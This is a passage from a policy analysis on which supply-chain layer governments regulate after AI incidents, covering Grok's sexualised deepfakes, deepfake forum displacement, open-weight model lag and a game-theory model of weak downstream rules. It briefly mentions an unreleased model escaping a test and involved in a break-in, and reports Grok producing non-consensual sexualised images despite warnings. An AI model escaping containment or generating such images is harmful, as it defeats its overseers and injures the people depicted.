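| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 | 84.6% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 | 71.1% |

Chips and computing are the most concentrated by this measure, but the index also depends on how many companies are in each group. Compared with a perfectly even distribution, models score about 44 times higher, chips and computing about 40 times, and data 15 times.

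A rule on chips has one main addressee, Nvidia, while a rule on models has several, because ties are spread more evenly among the leading model companies. In the chip and computing network, Nvidia has ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, over three times as many as AMD, the next highest. In the model network, OpenAI has 213 such ties, Google 177 and Anthropic 168.

These figures count relationships rather than revenue, and Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They began their search with 36 large model providers, so their coverage is best around those companies. They give no separate concentration figures for platforms or product operators, the two layers that legislators regulate most often after a harmful output.

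Other evidence suggests that the distribution and product layers differ greatly in how many companies they contain. A handful of networks and two app stores dominate distribution, whereas *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes the companies that build on or modify other firms' models as a large and growing part of the industry. The 14 chatbot laws of 2026 therefore bind a layer with many small companies in it. A legislature that wanted to regulate as few companies as possible would have started with chips. Legislators may, however, have been thinking mainly of OpenAI and Character.AI.

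### Drafts already in hand

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation of why governments act when they do. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his account, in which three "streams" develop independently: problems that people want solved, proposed policies, and politics, including the national mood and who holds power. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a brief "policy window". Attention soon moves elsewhere, so a proposal usually has to exist before the window opens.

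A disaster can open a policy window. Kingdon called such disasters focusing events, and Thomas Birkland later made the term more precise. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden and fairly rare event that harms, or threatens to harm, a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of almost simultaneously. He calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract. He developed the theory in *After Disaster* from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

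If this account is right, the layer a government regulates after an incident depends largely on which layer the available draft law already covered. Britain fits this account very well, because Parliament had passed the offence of creating intimate images before the Grok scandal and ministers only had to bring it into force. If ministers had mainly wanted to regulate whoever was easiest to reach, a new duty on X would have made more sense than an offence that applies to anonymous users.

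The EU fits this explanation less well because legislators had to write the ban on nudification tools themselves, although the Digital Omnibus was already moving through Parliament. The package postponed duties that would otherwise have begun in August 2026, so legislators needed to finish before then. A separate bill on nudification would not have had that deadline.

The Take It Down Act is a counterexample, because Senator Cruz's office wrote the bill from scratch in response to the school cases. It became law 19 months after those cases, and the delay shows why an existing draft is an advantage.

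Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law has passed or failed than before, because either outcome can be explained by saying the window was open or had closed. It also explains little about why the original drafters chose one layer over another. Reachability could have influenced them years before the incident.

### Regulators, headlines and legal limits

Agencies that already have power over a layer tend to act on that layer first. The FCC's ruling on AI voices and the rule on renting chips remotely each came within three weeks of the scandal. Both agencies already had authority over the subject and were already working on it, and both factors probably helped them act quickly.

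After the Grok scandal, however, legislators acted faster than regulators. Figueiredo (2026), in *X's Grok deepfakes scandal has seen limber lawmaking eclipse regulatory response*, found in May that none of the investigations opened early in the year had finished, while Britain and the EU had already made hurried changes to their laws. This may also help to explain why the EU imposed rules on toolmakers. The Commission could already pursue X as a platform under the Digital Services Act, so the gap in the law concerned the product. Filling that gap was sensible even though X was easier to reach.

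The publicity an incident receives is a poor guide to which layer lawmakers will regulate. Headlines in January named Grok and X, but governments that saw the same coverage targeted different layers. Publicity also does not guarantee a law. The OpenAI break-in is tied for the most repeated item in Cen and colleagues' dataset, appearing in 35 documents from 18 publishers. It led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI and a letter from Senator Josh Hawley with 16 questions, but no new federal duty.

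Lobbying and legal limits are more useful for explaining where rules fail or shrink. The veto of California's SB 1047 is one example. According to MultiState, the final version of a broad Texas AI law applied many of its original private-sector duties only to public bodies. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that New York amended its RAISE Act to match what the governor's office had asked for. Brennen describes the near-total collapse of broad state rules against algorithmic discrimination, including a drastic reduction of Colorado's law. Company resistance to broad duties could have produced these changes, but so could legislators' honest doubts about the cost, and comparing the earlier and later texts cannot separate the two.

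Federal pressure probably affected the states as well. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order spared laws on child safety and data centres, the two areas where states were especially active at the time. Brennen cautions that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

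American law also makes platforms harder to regulate than their size and visibility suggest. Section 230 and the courts' free-speech rulings protect social networks in the United States, whereas India could threaten X's safe harbour. The same company can therefore be much easier for one government to regulate than for another.

### Congress after the Hugging Face break-in

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis is that Congress had still not enacted a law on frontier developers by early December, even though OpenAI is American and had publicly admitted its models' role in the break-in. The June export controls on Anthropic had also shown how quickly the government could act against a frontier developer.

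In September, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI measures. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the incidents and a series of warnings from AI researchers revived some of these. For instance, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their existing bill for a federal testing programme.

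A warning may have mattered more than the break-in for the bill that some negotiators thought had the best chance. LaCasse reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on it largely because of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. The bill also built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had got through committee in the previous Congress, which is what Kingdon would expect.

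Congress lacked political agreement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson saying that AI companies "can self-police", and reports that Trump had dismissed the issue as a "hoax". Supporters of regulation disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) write in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation.

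Corporate opposition alone cannot explain the stalemate, because the industry was not united against regulation. Stanciuc reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for the industry to slow down, with Musk's support. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements, though a company can want a federal law and still resist particular duties in it.

Still, Congress's inaction is limited evidence of how it treats AI developers in particular, because it rarely passes AI laws about any layer. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists only one federal law affecting private AI companies from 2023 to 2025, the Take It Down Act.

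It may also be too early to call the response a failure. DeLeo and colleagues describe how the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. That took 17 months, whereas fewer than five had passed since OpenAI's announcement. Their other comparison, to school shootings, is less encouraging. Shootings regularly dominate debate but seldom change policy, because the opposing sides already disagree about the cause and compete to promote their own solutions. By September, the dispute over frontier AI was similar in some ways. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the politics may change before the drafts are revised.

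Some states have meanwhile passed laws that bind developers. In August, Steptoe (2026) listed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the enacted restrictions. California then enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both Californian bills in early 2025, so the break-in cannot have inspired them. Most of the leading American developers are in California, so the state's choice is consistent with the idea that lawmakers regulate the layer they can reach, as well as with Kingdon's account.

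### Whether reachability is a good reason

Lawmakers can have good reason to regulate the party they can reach, because a rule that nobody can enforce prevents nothing, however well it matches the cause. Suppose a ban on nudification apps would prevent 90 of every 100 fake nudes if all the apps obeyed, but the government can compel only a tenth of them, so the ban prevents about nine. A removal duty would limit the harm in only 30 of every 100 cases if platforms always complied, but they comply nine times out of ten, so the duty helps in 27. With these invented numbers, the legislature does better by binding the platform, even though the app is more to blame.

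The defence fails when the party lawmakers can reach has no way to prevent the harm. A chip maker might comply perfectly with a rule on fake nudes and still prevent none, because it has no control over the pictures. Reachability is therefore a good reason to choose one party over another only if both can do something about the harm. It also does little to justify the many state laws aimed at individual deepfake makers, whom police often fail to find.

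Governments can also change whom they can reach. India's 2021 rules require large social networks to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in the country, and the government wrote to X's officer when it demanded answers about Grok. Identity checks on cloud customers could similarly make some anonymous app owners traceable. A legislature that assumes it cannot change whom it can reach may overlook a simple rule that would let it regulate the right company later.

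There is also a political risk, because once a law has passed, lawmakers can say they have dealt with the problem, and public attention moves on. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a law passed after a disaster does not prove that the government has learned from it, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes. If the first law binds only the convenient party, lawmakers may not regulate the company that made the tool until there is another scandal.

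## Whether a rule on one layer prevents recurrence

A law passed after a scandal can stop the company involved from repeating its failure, make the same harm rarer whoever causes it, or limit the damage after the harm has happened. A law that does one of these may do little for the others. While Indonesia's block on Grok lasted, it kept most Indonesians from using that chatbot to digitally undress people in photographs, but they could still use other tools to do it. A deadline for removing such pictures helps victims but doesn't stop anyone from making them.

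### A rough estimate of how much a rule prevents

How much of a harm a rule prevents, counting every source, depends on how much of it passes through the regulated layer, how well the companies there comply, and how much of the blocked activity moves elsewhere:

*share prevented = share of harm passing through the layer × compliance × (1 − displacement)*

Suppose that 80% of fake nudes come from commercial apps, that a ban stops 90% of those, and that half of the blocked activity moves to other tools. The ban then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of all fake nudes. In this hypothetical case, a regulator could report excellent compliance while most of the harm continued. Perfect compliance would raise the share prevented only to 40%, whereas it would rise to 54% if a quarter of the blocked activity moved to other tools instead of half.

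The estimate is crude because it counts every picture equally, although one posted on an obscure forum may never reach the victim's classmates. Displacement also varies a lot between products. Many people who typed a request under a stranger's photograph on X would probably not have installed special software to get the same result, so a smaller share of misuse may move to other tools when a rule covers an easy, popular product than when it covers a specialist one.

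A removal rule such as the American 48-hour deadline needs a different calculation, because it can reduce a picture's views but doesn't prevent anyone from creating it. If half of the views occur before the platform removes the picture, perfect compliance prevents at most half of them. With 90% compliance the maximum is 45%, and it is lower if people share copies on other services. The 48 hours also start only when the victim complains, so a picture she discovers after a week may already have received most of its views.

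### Grok's output after the restrictions

X first restricted Grok's image feature by charging for it. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), from 9 January most users on X needed a paid subscription to make or edit images, but they could get round this by using the standalone Grok app, which still generated images without one. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that one model can have several interfaces, so limiting one leaves the others open.

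The broader restrictions of 14 January reduced Grok's visible output of sexualised images but did not end it. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that when nine reporters prompted Grok, it still produced such images in some cases, even after they warned it that the people shown did not consent. However, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood" of them.

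The best measurement comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as abusive, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the image conversations analysed, or 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

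Abusive images appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day their share rose slightly above 6%. The restrictions therefore did not stop Grok from producing them again. How far the restrictions reduced the problem is much harder to say, because the researchers have no comparable sample from before January. They also cannot determine the total number of abusive images from their sample, and they had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, possibly because X had removed some of them.

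Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear, although X's announcement and much of the public anger had focused on bikinis. About 54% involved a request for a sexualised outfit. Users may have switched to requests that the new filters missed, but without earlier figures this is only a guess.

Nine accounts made the requests in 20.3% of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users made them in 56.2%. X could have prevented about a fifth of the abuse in the sample by suspending those nine accounts early, provided their owners did not come back under other names. Nobody appears to have measured how many of Grok's users moved to other companies' tools, so the restrictions provide evidence about compliance but almost none about displacement.

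### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Better evidence on displacement comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes. It shut down in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider", which it did not name, had permanently withdrawn service. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but no one has established that the vote caused the withdrawal.

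Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used a method called synthetic control to examine what happened next on three other forums. For each forum, they weighted other pornographic sections of the same site so that their average closely matched the deepfake section's activity before the vote. They then used that average to predict how active the deepfake section would have been without the vote or the closure.

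| Forum section | Average weekly change against the prediction |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes, first forum | 737 more posts, 111 more new contributors |
| AI-generated images, second forum | 103 more posts, 11 more new contributors |
| "Fakes", second forum | No significant change in posts |
| "Celebrities", second forum | No significant change in posts |
| Requests, anonymous message board | 3,294 more posts |

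The researchers tested whether chance could explain these increases by repeating the analysis on sections that should not have been affected. All five increases in the table were larger, relative to the earlier fit, than any in those tests. The message board result is the weakest because the board had only ten usable sections, so any given section had a one-in-ten chance of showing the largest relative increase by luck.

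The study is good evidence that closing one large site did not reduce activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there. According to figures the researchers cite, MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts over roughly seven years, or around 130 a week. The first forum alone gained more than five times as many. Former MrDeepfakes users could account for all of that only if they had become far more active, so some of the growth probably came from better and cheaper AI tools. Comparing deepfake sections with ordinary pornography does not control for this, because better AI tools would not have increased ordinary pornography posts in the same way.

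Activity on the first forum began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, weeks before the House vote and around a British deadline for platforms to assess illegal content. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the American bill, the British deadline and the closure.

The study also cannot show whether the 48-hour removal duty works, because its data end in September 2025 and the duty began in May 2026. It found no sign that the forums were taking material down, but the Act did not yet require them to. The results concern a site's closure and the prospect of a law, so a later study of enforcement could reach a different conclusion.

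### FOSTA as a precedent for platform liability

Congress had already tried to reduce a harm by making platforms liable when it passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) in 2018. The law removed part of platforms' Section 230 protection in sex trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Two large sites for sex advertising stopped operating within two weeks of the vote in Congress, but this was a poor measure of the law's success. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise a 2022 evaluation by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, sex advertisements and visits to sites outside American jurisdiction had both risen significantly.

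It is also doubtful how much of this FOSTA caused. Federal agents seized Backpage, one of the two sites, days before the president signed the Act, and the charges rested on older laws. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once by March of that year. It also found that investigators had more difficulty gathering evidence because platforms had moved abroad.

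FOSTA is a better guide to what will happen to specialist deepfake forums than to what will happen to large social networks. A site that exists for one kind of content can move to another country and keep most of its users. Instagram or Snapchat cannot move without giving up its American business, and a victim's classmates are unlikely to follow a picture to an offshore forum. A removal duty is also much narrower than the liability FOSTA created, so it gives mainstream platforms less reason to leave the market or ban a whole category of lawful content.

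### Nudification services and downloadable models

Tools for making fake nudes are cheap and plentiful. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gibson and colleagues of 20 nudification websites. The sites required almost no technical skill, and some charged as little as $0.06 per image. At that price, a user whose usual site disappears loses very little by switching to another.

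However, the sites share suppliers. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them (73%), while Google's sign-in service worked on 53. If each site did equal harm, 73% would be the share passing through the layer in the estimate above. A duty on hosts to drop identified nudification services would reach most of the sites, but displacement could be high because many other companies sell hosting. The closure of MrDeepfakes suggests that losing a supplier can shut a site permanently, even when the activity continues elsewhere.

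Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies. The others mostly target individuals who make, request or share the images. Minnesota then passed a law in May 2026 against providing nudification services, including through a website or app.

#### Models that survive a ban

Downloadable models are harder to remove than websites. In a 2025 study cited by Ding and colleagues, Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models for making deepfakes, mostly sexual ones. People had made these variants by further training general models, often on photographs of a particular person, and about 20 photographs were enough.

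In 2025 a large model-sharing site banned models of real people, and users then moved about 5,000 of them to another site. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites this as an example of how harmful models can move to other platforms instead of disappearing, because nobody can fully recall a model after its release.

Cui and colleagues found more evidence of this on an anonymous message board in early 2026. Of the sexual models its users shared, 63% had been deleted by their original host at least once but could still be downloaded elsewhere. The researchers could not count models that vanished completely, so this figure does not measure how often deletion fails. Still, a ban works better before a model is published than afterwards.

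A rule on commercial products could miss much of the abuse found in the same study. Over 41 days, the researchers identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the board. Downloadable models dominated, with one model used for 66.5% of the videos and one family of models for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images. A company that only offers an online service had no control over these models.

Nearly 56% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities. These pictures rarely left the discussion where they first appeared, so many victims may never learn of them. A rule that requires removal only after the victim complains cannot help victims who don't know the pictures exist.

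Still, the board is a poor guide to where most fake images come from, because it attracts people who already know about specialist tools. Its output averaged about 590 items a day, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced around 270,000 sexualised images a day at its peak. The totals are not directly comparable because Grok's pictures were often less explicit, but the difference is so large that a rule on mainstream products could prevent many abusive pictures without affecting the specialist forums.

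### How long a rule on a few developers stays effective

How quickly open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones hardly matters for fake nudes, because much older models are good enough to make them. It matters much more for abilities that only the most advanced models have, such as finding serious weaknesses in software.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity specifically.

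A rule that makes a few American companies restrict a dangerous ability might therefore keep it from the public for only three to seven months. For example, the June export controls on Anthropic forced it to withdraw two models, but a few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, as reported in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*

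A delay of a few months can still be valuable, but only if defenders use it to repair weaknesses. Even then, the benefit is smaller than that of permanent prevention.

Extending the rule to open-weight developers would help only before release, and only with developers the government can reach. After release, a cloud company may still be able to stop some uses of the largest models, because they need expensive hardware.

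### How a weak downstream rule can backfire

A rule can move harm to services it doesn't cover. It can also change how much other companies in the same supply chain spend on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a safety standard that applies only to app makers could leave their products less safe than they would be with no standard.

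Their model has two companies, a developer of a general-purpose model and an app maker that adapts it. They act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the app maker or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a certain level of safety.
4. The app maker decides whether to take part and, if so, how much safety to add.
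5. The product earns revenue, which rises with its final safety.

Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of that amount. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing.

A simple case shows the mechanism. Let *d* be the safety that the developer provides and *s* the final safety of the product. Revenue equals *s*, and the companies split it equally:

*developer's profit = s/2 − d²*

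*app maker's profit = s/2 − (s − d)²*

With no regulation, the app maker earns the most by adding 0.25 to the product's safety level, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this and also earns the most by adding 0.25. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the app maker to reach 0.49, slightly less than the product had anyway. The developer can then leave all the safety work to the app maker, which must add the full 0.49 itself. This leaves the app maker with a profit of only 0.005, which is still better than pulling out, and raises the developer's profit to 0.245. The product ends up slightly less safe than before, even though the app maker has nearly doubled its effort.

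| Rule | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| App maker must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| App maker must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and app maker 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the app maker alone makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing as before, so the rule changes nothing. Above 0.50, the rule improves safety. The rule therefore reduces safety only when it is weak, requiring no more than the companies would have done anyway.

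A strict rule on the app maker alone can reach the same safety level as a rule on both companies, but in this case it takes all of the app maker's profit. A slightly stricter rule could drive the app maker out of business unless the developer contributed more. With minimums for both, each company earns more than it did without regulation, because each already wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so until the law made it credible.

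#### What the result depends on

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the app maker will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs have this form. They also find the effect in simulations where companies choose performance as well as safety. The effect does not require the equal split used here, but depends on other assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the app maker can make up for any safety work the developer skips. The app maker often can't, because only the developer can retrain the model. If the app maker could not meet the standard with an unsafe model, the developer would lose a customer by cutting its safety work, so it would have less incentive to cut it.

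The developer must also be willing to make its model less safe because of a rule on its customers. That is plausible if most of its revenue comes from one regulated market, but less so for a company like OpenAI, which uses its models in its own products and sells them to thousands of businesses. In almost 45% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues reviewed, the developer and the operator were the same company, so there was no one else to shift the safety work to.

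In a Fast Company Middle East article about the research, Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law. California's and New York's chatbot laws are structured in the way that could backfire, because they bind operators and probably not firms that only supply a model. But a developer would not otherwise have provided many of the things these laws require, such as daily time limits and age checks. The risk is greatest for requirements that overlap with a developer's own work, such as stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. No study has yet shown that a developer reduced its safety work because of either law.

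### Duties shared along the chain

A real law can require companies to share information, pay jointly for harm and report failures to whoever can fix them, but it cannot require a safety level of 0.5 because nobody has a single scale for safety.

The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their models' capabilities and limits to the companies that build on them. Developers of free open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable. The disclosure requirement makes it harder for developers to leave safety to their customers without the customers knowing, but it does not oblige developers to fix what they disclose.

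Disclosure also has limits. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, may not know about it either, or may have built a part that becomes risky only in combination with someone else's. Requiring suppliers to share information solves only the first problem. For the other two, companies that see a failure have to report it back to those that can repair it.

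American rules require a hospital that learns a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death to tell the manufacturer as well as the regulator. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, which lawmakers have postponed, a deployer that discovers a serious incident involving a high-risk system must tell the system's provider. But the provider may be a small firm that licensed its model from another company, and the fault may lie in the model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a related weakness in the Act, which defines "serious incident" only in terms of systems but uses the same definition in its rules for models.

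A regulator must also know which model a product uses before it can pass a report on to the model's developer. Ding and colleagues note that nudification services do not specify their models, so outsiders cannot tell which developer's model is responsible. Public records cannot fill the gap because they omit private deals, a limitation Cen and colleagues acknowledge in their own supply-chain map. Requiring operators to tell the regulator in confidence who supplies their model would easily solve this for companies that obey the law, but it would do little about a service that hides its owner.

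Joint liability deals with money rather than information. Suppose a court awards a family €1 million and finds the app maker 80% responsible and the developer 20%, but the app maker is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the family receives €200,000. Under joint liability, the family can collect the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover €800,000 from the app maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

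Joint liability gives a developer a strong reason to check whom it supplies and to keep its own model safe, so it would discourage the behaviour in the backfire model. But a developer that might have to pay for every customer's mistakes could also refuse to supply small companies or charge them more. This is less of a problem if the developer is liable only when its own model was defective. Even then, joint liability does not help against an anonymous app running a free model from developers who have no money.

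### Matching harms to layers

The layer that can prevent a harm is often different from the one that can limit the damage, and most rules can be evaded.

| Harm | Who can prevent it | Who can limit the damage | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes from a mainstream product | Product operator | Platforms | Users who switch to other tools |
| Fake nudes from a downloaded model | Developers and model-sharing sites, before release | Platforms | Copies people already have |
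| Deceptive calls with a false number | Telephone carriers | Telephone carriers | The same recording on social media |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm | Product operator, and the developer for faults in the model | Product operator | Models that people run privately |
| An unreleased model escaping a test | Model developer | Model developer and the company attacked | Developers outside the government's reach |
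| Cyberattacks using an advanced model | Model developer | Software companies that repair weaknesses | Open-weight models, after some months |
| Diversion of advanced chips | Exporters and data-centre operators | Cloud companies that end rentals | Small rentals from several operators |

*Mapping AI Policy* recommends upstream rules for material that anyone can recognise as harmful. That criterion is less reliable for deciding who can stop the material than for deciding who can judge it. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for acting upstream, but a developer cannot control a model that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers therefore also need a rule for platforms, even though it will always come too late to prevent the first copy.

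For chatbots, whether a rule on operators or one on developers would prevent a recurrence depends on whether the fault lies in a product decision or in the model's training. A law that binds only one group will work for some incidents and fail for others that look the same to the family involved.

Downloaded image models are the hardest case, because no company is involved when someone runs one at home. Here it may be worth pursuing individuals after all. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of skilled users made much of the material on the message board, often at other people's request, and that one of them had produced 780 items. Identifying such a person takes police time, but stopping one would prevent far more abuse than punishing one teenager, and would also remove someone who teaches others how to make the material.
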